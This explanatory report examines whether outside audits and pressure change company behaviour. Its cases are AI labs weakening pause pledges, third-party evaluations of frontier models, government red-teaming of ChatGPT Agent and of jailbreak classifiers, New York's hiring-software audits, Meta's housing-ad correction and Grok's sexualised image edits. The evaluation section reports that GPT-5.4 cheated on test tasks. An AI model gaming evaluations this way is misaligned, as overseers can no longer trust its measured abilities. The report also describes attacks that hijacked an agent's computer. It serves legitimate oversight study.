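Anthropic explained at length why it had weakened its safety policy, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind when they weakened theirs. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it.

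The Seoul pledge, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows companies to make changes of this kind if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. But the signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within their limits. It is debatable whether giving up a unilateral pause changes the approach to that promise or abandons it.

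The 2026 index reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Policy researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost.

A promise to pause is difficult to score because its value depends on what the company does when the promise becomes hard to keep. Before 2026, scorers who gave Anthropic credit for its pledge were crediting behaviour that nobody had yet observed. The pledge may still have been useful while it lasted, because engineers who feared a pause had a reason to finish safeguards early, and a later change of policy doesn't undo that work. To find out whether the pledge sped up the work, researchers would need to know when Anthropic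 would have built the safeguards without it.

Karnofsky's explanation also suggests that strict promises can make a company's own testing less reliable. A developer that must pause when it finds a dangerous ability has a strong reason not to find one, much as the Gujarat plants had a reason to hire lenient auditors. Scorecards that reward strict promises could add to this pressure unless someone independent does the testing. By the same reasoning, Anthropic may now find it easier to report a dangerous ability frankly, though it is also less obliged to act on it.

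A company can interpret a promise narrowly without withdrawing it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as having a high level of hacking ability. Critics said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it could not yet measure reliably. No independent body had the power to decide who was right before the release. A scorer who read only the framework could not have known which interpretation OpenAI would choose.

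If public scoring is to discourage companies from abandoning promises, doing so should lower their scores. The 2026 panel's first recommendation to Anthropic was to restore its commitment to pause, and reviewers wrote that such retreats had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. The panel may have given it credit for other changes, such as a commitment to outside audits, and might have graded it higher still if it had kept the pledge. Because reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, Anthropic cannot tell how much the reversal affected its grade. Of the four companies criticised in the index for weakening their pledges, two received a higher framework grade than in December, one received the same grade, and only Google DeepMind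 received a lower one.

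## What companies are known to have done after outside audits

Scorecards rate companies on what they publish and promise, but seldom show whether they fix the faults that outsiders find in their models. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, covers 449 reports on leading AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The four researchers searched for public evidence that companies or policymakers had acted on the findings.

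| | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a named model or developer that may be a safety hazard by developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate and publicly credited company response | 25 |
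| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

The researchers found no qualifying response to 86% of the most serious findings. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. This is a narrower claim than saying that companies ignored 86% of the warnings.

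### What counts as a response

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the evaluation. Suppose an institute reports that a chatbot's safety filter fails in Welsh. The company's response counts if it writes that it retrained the filter because of the report, but not if it writes only that it has "improved safety in many languages", even if its engineers spent a month on the institute's findings.

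This rule avoids crediting an audit with every improvement that follows it. But it misses fixes that companies don't announce, and they can have good reasons for not announcing them. Describing a fix publicly may show attackers where to look for the same weakness in a rival's model. A company may also fix the fault in its next model without mentioning the report about the old one. And companies had only about three months to respond to a finding published in August 2026 before the study appeared.

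The rule can also include changes that an audit didn't cause. A company may credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, perhaps because its own staff had found the same fault. Giving credit is easy, and it may earn the company some goodwill when the evaluator is a government institute.

Some findings may not need a fix, because evaluators also make mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks. The playbook explains in detail what evaluators should report, but it doesn't discuss how developers should respond.

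### How far the true rate could be from 14%

The 25 documented responses are 14% of the 179 findings. Two unknown numbers separate this figure from the share of findings that really led to a fix. Let p be the share of the 25 credited changes that the companies would have made anyway, and q the share of the other 154 findings that led to a fix without public credit. The true share is

(25 × (1 − p) + 154 × q) ÷ 179.

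Without assumptions about p and q, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. If every credited change is genuine, it is at least 14%. The table shows some cases in between.

| Other findings that led to a silent fix (q) | All credited changes genuine (p = 0) | Half would have happened anyway (p = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 7% |
| 10% | 23% | 16% |
| 25% | 35% | 28% |
| 50% | 57% | 50% |

Silent fixes matter much more than undeserved credit, because there are about six times as many findings without a documented response as with one. Even if all 25 credits were undeserved, the true share would still exceed 14% if companies had silently acted on about one in six of the other findings. But reports would have led to a fix in most cases only if companies had silently acted on at least 42% of those findings. That is possible, but there is no reason in the public record to assume it.

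Checking a small random sample of the 154 findings would narrow the range a lot. If companies opened their records on 40 of them, and 10 of those turned out to have led to a silent fix, q would probably lie between 14% and 40%. If the public credits were also all genuine, the true share would be between about 26% and 49%.

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs. Such procedures would also improve the evidence. If a developer had to answer each serious finding by a fixed date, saying whether it had fixed the fault, already had a fix under way, disputed the finding or accepted the risk, far fewer of the 154 cases would be unknown. (Casper is also one of the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for more outside audits,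 so he had a position on the subject before the study.)

### Faults that government testers reported

The clearest examples of companies acting on outside findings come from government testing. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with two government testing bodies, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The companies fixed some of the problems before release, but others were discovered only in products already in use.

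OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them. CAISI had early access to the product but seems to have found these flaws after its release.

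The speed of the repair is good evidence that the report caused it. If OpenAI's own staff would otherwise have found and fixed the flaws at some point in the following year, with each of about 250 working days equally likely, the chance of their doing so on the next working day was 0.4%. As with the emails about Heartbleed, the warning clearly brought the repair forward, but nobody can tell by how much, perhaps a week or a year.

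AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says that some led to product changes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of the *classifiers*, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

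Repeated testing gives each repair something like a baseline, because the same testers see the safeguards before and after it. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, when a successful attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. However, OpenAI also ran three other testing campaigns, totalling more than 5,000 hours, and worked with other outside testers. AISI's reports can explain why OpenAI fixed the specific weaknesses they described, but the general improvement had several possible causes.

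The repairs may also have prevented less harm than one would expect from their number. OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts and let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. This helped the testers find weaknesses that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Government testers found weaknesses before and after Anthropic released the models. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses and improved its detection of disguised requests. In response to another attack, it restructured the whole system of safeguards instead of blocking that one method.

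The patches are easier to attribute to the testers than the restructuring is. A company has little other reason to patch a newly reported weakness, whereas engineers may have wanted a redesign for months and used the report to justify it. The order of public events can be misleading, because work may start long before it is announced. IBM's engineers, for example, had begun work on its new face classifier well before the *Gender Shades* auditors contacted the company. Anthropic gives no dates for the individual reports and repairs, so readers cannot check how soon each repair followed its report.

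Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, which benefit from appearing responsive. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration but lists no repairs and refers readers to the companies' posts. Three records would make the case much stronger: the dated report, the company's internal log showing whether staff already knew about the fault, and a later test by the same outsiders. (Following dated evidence through a single case in this way is called *process tracing*.)

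OpenAI and Anthropic chose which repairs to describe in their posts, and neither says how many reports led to no change, so readers cannot use the posts to calculate a response rate. In the Belfer study, Casper and colleagues can calculate a rate, but only for published findings. They may miss weaknesses that testers reported privately and companies quickly fixed.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

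When evaluators need inside access to a model, the developer usually has some say over what they publish. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that developers also largely control who does the tests and how people interpret the results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some evaluators also depend on developers for money.

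In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The negotiations concerned embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. The companies feared that these evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. Proposals included having company staff watch them at work and barring them from working at two developers at once.

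*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the rest of the Reuters report. According to the two sources, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed only secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

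In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. It said some of the information involved could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. METR published the first results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

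METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, though they can't evaluate it. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public, despite Anthropic's power to redact. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

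Restrictions on publication can make companies look either more or less responsive than they are. Let r be the share of all adverse findings that a company fixes, a the chance that a fixed finding reaches the public, and b the chance that an unfixed one does. Among published findings, the share that the company fixed is

r × a ÷ (r × a + (1 − r) × b).

This equals r only if a and b are the same. The next table uses invented figures for a company that fixes 40 of 100 findings.

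| What reaches the public | Fixed findings published | Unfixed findings published | Apparent response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all findings | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Mostly findings the company has fixed | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| Mostly findings the company has not fixed | 4 | 30 | 12% |

The pattern in the second row would arise if a company approved reports more readily once it had good news to add. The third row is also plausible, because confidentiality is often strictest before release, when faults are easiest to fix quietly. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists terms that apparently applied to outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. The testers could publish tests of the released model without permission, but needed approval to publish what they had learned from earlier versions. Such rules may help explain why the Belfer study found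 so few documented responses. Nobody knows which kind of selection is stronger.

A company can also prevent a finding by refusing the test. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to give AISI its latest model at the time. A refused test adds nothing to a count of unanswered findings, so a company that refuses outside testing could look better by that measure than one that allows testing but is slow to fix problems.

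### New York City's audits of hiring software

A law can require companies to publish audit results rather than leave publication to negotiation. New York City began enforcing such a law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. It applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools.

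The main measure is the *impact ratio*, the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not itself require an employer to fix or stop using a tool with a poor result.

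For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

An employer that posted no audit may still have obeyed the law, because it may not use such software or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrides other factors. A company whose recruiters give a computer's score the same weight as an interview can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot see how its recruiters weigh the two. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases like this, where outsiders cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer complied.

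Eighteen of the 391 employers posted an audit, but calculating the compliance rate requires knowing how many of the 391 the law covered. The rate would be 4.6% if the law covered all of them, 18% if it covered 100, including the 18 that posted audits, and 100% if it covered only those 18.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later reviewed the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied on public complaints to find violations, but the city's helpline operators failed to direct three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers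 were obeying the law.

Both reviews covered the same companies, so the difference between 1 and 17 came from how closely officials looked. If the department adopts stricter checks, recorded violations will probably rise, as reported pollution did in Gujarat, even if employers behave no worse.

Neither review shows whether hiring tools became less biased, because neither measured the same tools before and after the law took effect. Wright and colleagues counted documents, and the Comptroller assessed enforcement. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, but this could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results had decided the law did not apply to them. An employer might also have dropped a biased tool because of its audit, which would be a success for the law but leave no public audit.

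Even a rise in the impact ratio from one year's audit to the next would not prove that a tool had improved. Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants and interviews only those with high scores, who make up 20% of the men and 12% of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.6. The next year the employer has more vacancies and lowers the required score, so 80% of the men and 70% of the women get an interview. The ratio rises to about 0.88, although the software scores applicants the same way as before.

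Employers outside New York may not be a good comparison group, because software companies sell the same products across the country, and a fix made for New York could also reach employers in other cities. A more direct test would be to run the same job applications through the versions of each tool sold before and after July 2023, but this is only possible if the software companies kept the old versions.

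## Meta's housing-advertisement settlement

In June 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reached a settlement with the US Justice Department that led to numerical targets, whereas New York's law on hiring software makes employers publish audits but sets no minimum result. The department had accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, in how it chose who saw housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a corrective system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), and to let an outside reviewer check its results.

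### The audits and the lawsuit

Advertisers on Facebook choose an audience, such as adults in one city, but Facebook's software picks which of those people see the ad. It favours people it predicts will click. If women click on a certain kind of ad more often than men, the software may show it mostly to women even though the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

Outsiders can detect this by running two different ads at the same time for the same audience. If the ads reach different groups, the advertiser's targeting cannot be the reason. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues used such paired ads in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) and found that an ad's content and its budget both skewed delivery, even with inclusive targeting.

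That audit came too late to have started the legal case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), a federal housing official filed a complaint about both targeting and delivery in August 2018, and the housing department charged the company in March 2019. The paper appeared in April 2019. It may still have strengthened the case, because the Justice Department did not sue until June 2022. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, credit journalists, civil-rights auditors and academics with showing that the algorithms needed to change. The dates are not enough to determine how much each group contributed.

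The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) challenged Facebook for letting advertisers target people by traits such as sex, offering a tool that found new users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and using delivery algorithms that relied partly on protected traits. A 2019 settlement with civil-rights groups had already restricted the targeting options and modified the tool. The 2022 settlement ended the tool for housing ads and required the company to correct its ad delivery.

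### How the correction works

The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it, and adjusts as the ad runs:

1. The advertiser declares that the ad is for housing, which switches the system on.
2. Meta estimates each group's *eligible ratio*. This is the group's share of all the ad views, on any subject, that people in the chosen audience had in the past 30 days. Heavy users therefore count for more.
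3. Once the ad is running, Meta measures each group's *delivery ratio*, its share of the views of this ad.
4. Software uses the difference to raise or lower the bid that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf for each possible viewer.
5. Meta measures again and repeats the adjustment.

The settlement's measure of skew, called *variance*, is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

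If women have 50% of the eligible views but 60% of the actual ones, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%, so a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men for the shares to match. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

Changing a bid works because ads compete in an auction for each view. An ad's score is

bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score.

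A hypothetical ad with a bid of 4, a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.10 scores 0.30 (4 × 0.05 + 0.10) and loses to a rival that scores 0.32. If the system raises the bid by a fifth, to 4.8, the ad scores 0.34 and wins. Advertisers don't see the bids or the adjustments.

Meta tested two versions of the system in a two-week randomised trial, which its engineers describe in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). One version could only raise bids, and the other could also lower them. Both reduced variance relative to a control group, and the second seemed to reduce it more.

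### Targets and the reviewer's findings

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the share of housing ads with a variance of no more than 10% and the share with a variance of no more than 5%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, published the results in a series of reports, including *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). The table covers ads with at least 300 views and gives the targets in brackets.

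| Share of ads within the limit | Sex, 10% limit | Sex, 5% limit | Race, 10% limit | Race, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 87.6% (80.6%) | 78.1% (68.5%) | 75.6% (69.7%) | 52.1% (48.5%) |
| May–August 2023 | 93.5% (84.8%) | 86.7% (73.4%) | 80.1% (74.0%) | 57.6% (52.6%) |
| September–December 2023 | 93.8% (90.2%) | 83.8% (78.3%) | 81.3% (80.1%) | 58.8% (56.8%) |
| May–August 2024 | 93.7% (90.2%) | 86.3% (78.3%) | 83.8% (80.1%) | 64.0% (56.8%) |

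Meta met every target in the table, and Guidehouse also verified compliance for the missing period, January to April 2024. But the figures have no baseline, because the first period began around the time Meta launched the system. Meta also changed which ads it counted. In 2023 it counted only ads that started and ended within the four-month period, but from 2024 it counted any ad that ended during the period. Longer-running ads give the system more time to make corrections, which may explain part of the later rise in the figures for race.

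Meta paid its own checker, as factories did in Gujarat's original audit system. It also proposed Guidehouse, though the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse recalculated the percentages from Meta's totals for each ad and got exactly the same results. This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but weaker evidence that the totals were right, because Guidehouse did not see the underlying records of individual views or run its own ads.

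Guidehouse tested parts of the calculation on ten million invented users, and this led to a repair. While examining the results, Meta found that many of the samples it used to estimate eligible ratios were too small. Guidehouse reported that in late 2023 only 89.8% of samples contained at least three-quarters of the people requested. By mid-2024, 99.93% of ads had samples that large every day. Guidehouse calculated that the small samples had not affected whether Meta met its targets.

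The results also depend on how Meta estimates race. Meta assigned people to a racial group if their estimated probability of belonging to it was at least 50%, which Guidehouse considered standard practice. When Guidehouse used a 60% threshold on the invented data, the share of ads within the 10% limit rose by about 2 points and the share within the 5% limit fell by about 2 points. In late 2023, Meta met the two race targets by only 1.2 and 2.0 points.

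### The independent experiments

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help by running the same ad twice, once with the correction and once without. They turned the correction on by declaring the ad as housing. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so those could not be run without the correction. The researchers therefore used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

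They ran 36 pairs, 18 to measure skew by race and 18 to measure skew by sex. Without the correction, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 race pairs. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.

Variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5% for 15 of 18 ads (83%). The settlement's targets for that limit were 78.3% of ads with at least 300 views and 84.5% of ads with more than 1,000. Without correction, these test ads would therefore have met the first target and narrowly missed the second. Real housing ads may be more skewed, but Meta could well have achieved some of its compliance on sex without the correction.

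Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery of the corrected ads as their baseline. This almost guarantees that corrected ads look close to the baseline, since they are being compared with their own average. A separate check makes this problem less serious, because about 43% of the voters whom Meta could match to an account were Black, against 42% in the assumed baseline, and the figures for sex matched too.

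The correction also reduced the number of different people an ad reached by 9.8% on average, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. These are largely the same finding, because both ads in a pair had the same budget. Reaching 9.8% fewer people for the same money raises the cost per person by

1 ÷ 0.902 − 1 ≈ 11%.

The two ads in each pair went to separate audiences so that they would not compete with each other. Chance differences between those audiences could therefore have affected the result for any one pair.

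A simpler method did better. Imana and colleagues divided the $20 equally among the four groups and ran a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could divide the budget for them using the estimates it already makes. (Aleksandra Korolova co-wrote both this evaluation and the 2019 audit, so she had criticised Meta's ad delivery before she tested the correction.)

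### Levelling down

A system can close the gap between two groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Critics call this *levelling down*. In the next table, men and women each have half of the eligible views, and everyone who sees the ad sees it once.

| Invented figures | Women who see the ad | Men who see the ad | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 500 | 300 | 800 | 12.5% |
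| Levelling down | 280 | 280 | 560 | 0% |
| Moving views from women to men | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0% |
| Raising men to the women's level | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0% |

All three corrections remove the skew and would count equally towards Meta's targets. But in the second row, 220 fewer women and 20 fewer men see the ad. With a $40 budget, the cost per person rises from 5 cents to about 7.

Imana and colleagues found this pattern in their ads for the hair product. They had expected Meta's software to skew these ads towards Black women when the correction was off. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad when the correction was on. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it, without a matching increase for the other.

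Whether levelling down harms people depends partly on what the ad offers. Only one household can rent a particular flat, and someone will probably still rent it if fewer people see the ad, but the change in audience affects who has a chance of getting it. In the second row, men's share of viewers rises from 37.5% to 50%, which may improve their chances even though fewer of them see the ad. But a mortgage lender can serve many customers, so anyone who misses its ad may lose an option.

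The targets also count views rather than people, so, as Imana and colleagues point out, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no variance by sex. And because each ad counts equally, Meta could meet the 81% race target for ads with more than 1,000 views while leaving the most-viewed 19% uncorrected. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the most-viewed 19% accounted for 79% of all views. This would be an easy way to game the target, but Imana and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

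### How much the settlement explains

Legal pressure almost certainly led Meta to introduce the system. In June 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice said its lawsuit would make Meta change ad delivery to address algorithmic discrimination "for the first time". The department had an interest in saying so, but the settlement named and described the system and set a deadline of 31 December 2022. Meta announced the launch in January 2023.

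Meta's statement, which TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts* reproduces in part, also links the system to the settlement. Meta said the launch followed more than a year of work with the department, so the work began after the housing department's charge but before the settlement. Meta also described the system as building on its "longstanding efforts" against discrimination. It might eventually have built something similar without the case, but it made no comparable correction in the more than three years between the charge and the settlement.

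The fine can hardly have been the reason. It was $115,054, the legal maximum, and Facebook's advertising revenue in 2021 was about $114.9 billion, or roughly the amount of the fine every half minute. The threat of further litigation probably mattered more, because the settlement would have lapsed if the two sides had not agreed on targets.

Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which had no court-approved targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label with three audiences. The table compares the results with the baseline they estimated, 42% Black viewers.

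| How they declared the ad | Share of views by Black users | Distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |

The correction was much stronger for housing ads, where a court could enforce it, than for job and credit ads. This suggests that the legal targets affected both whether Meta built the system and how well it worked. But the comparison uses only one ad, and Meta may have spent longer adjusting the system for housing. The housing case may also have affected job and credit ads, since Meta might never have corrected them without it.

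It is much less clear whether people were better served. In the paired ads, the correction made the mix of viewers more even but reduced the number of people reached. Neither Guidehouse nor Imana and colleagues measured who applied for a home or got one. The answer could differ between flats and mortgages, and between groups.

### After the settlement

The settlement's four-year term ended on 27 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five reviewer reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. There seem to be no public results for the remaining 22 months.

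*Into the Unknown* (2026), a paper on skewed ad delivery, described the system as still in use in May 2026. Neither Meta nor the department seems to have announced whether the system stayed in use after the term ended. Running the paired ads again now would show whether Meta still corrects housing ads as strongly as it did under court supervision.

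## Limits on Grok's image editing in 2026

Meta corrected its housing ads after one legal case that had run for years. In January 2026, newspapers, researchers, regulators on three continents and an app store put pressure on xAI within a few weeks, and the company twice limited what its chatbot, Grok, could do to photographs of real people. Outsiders almost certainly made xAI act, but it is much harder to say which ones.

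xAI owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. On 24 December 2025 Elon Musk, who controls both, announced that X users could have Grok edit images posted there, without the poster's permission. Someone could reply to a stranger's photo with "put her in a bikini", and Grok's public account would post the result for everyone to see. Interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, report Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. People could also make images privately in a separate Grok app and on Grok's website, where xAI had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since August.

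### The order of events

The dates below come mostly from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European research group AI Forensics, and from Harrison Dupré's *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026).

| Date | Outside pressure | What X, xAI or Musk did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | The press reports sexualised images of children. French prosecutors promise an investigation. India gives X 72 hours to report on its countermeasures. | Musk responds with a laughing emoji |
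| 3 January | Malaysia announces an investigation | Musk warns users against making illegal content |
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes a count. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X. The European Commission calls the images illegal. | |
| 7 January | Researcher Genevieve Oh's hourly count appears. WIRED reports explicit images on Grok's website. | |
| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | |
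| 8–9 January | | **Paywall:** on X, only subscribers can make or edit images with Grok |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok. Ofcom opens a formal investigation. | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | **Clothing ban:** Grok's X account may no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
| 15 January | Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sues xAI over images of her | xAI countersues |

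Before the paywall, British ministers had also threatened X with heavy fines or a block, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* (2026). Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the paywall did not cover the separate app, which stayed free. When X announced the clothing ban, it also promised that it and xAI would block such images in places where they were illegal. But reporters found the next day that the app and website still made realistic nude images of real people, even in Britain.

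### Counts of the images

Conger and colleagues used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts, about 35,000 a day. From 31 December to 8 January it posted more than 4.4 million, about 490,000 a day. These totals include images of every kind, so the reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January to find the sexualised ones, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

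The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the eleven days to 8 January. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The centre's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The centre counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and some of those people may have asked for the picture themselves.

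AI Forensics published measurements from before and after the paywall. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of the account's images from 25 December to 1 January and had a Google model classify them. The model labelled 53% as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar results. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. AI Forensics also reports that verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

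As a rough calculation, if verified users kept making as many images as before and everyone else stopped, every 100 images would become 22. At the old share, about 12 of those 22 would show people in minimal attire, down from 53 of the original 100. At the new share, about 2 would. The paywall would then explain most of the fall in the number of such images, but it could explain the fall in their share only if subscribers had asked for them much less often than other users. AI Forensics takes the lower share as a sign that X had added safeguards, though the craze may also have been passing.

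### Applying an interrupted time series

An *interrupted time series* compares the level and trend of an outcome before and after a dated event. Researchers measure the outcome many times, fit a line to the earlier measurements, and extend it past the event to estimate the counterfactual. Glass's study of the Connecticut speeding crackdown is an early example. If the event happens at time T, a simple version is

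Yₜ = a + b × t + c × Dₜ + d × (t − T) × Dₜ + random variation,

where Dₜ is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The old trend is b, the sudden jump is c, and d is the change in the trend. The estimated effect k days after the event is c + d × k.

AI Forensics' two measurements are too few to show a trend or the day the share of sexualised images fell, but they show that it fell before X announced the clothing ban late on 14 January. A study that dated the ban from the announcement would find sexualised images already rare and conclude that the ban had done little, even if engineers had switched on the safeguards days earlier.

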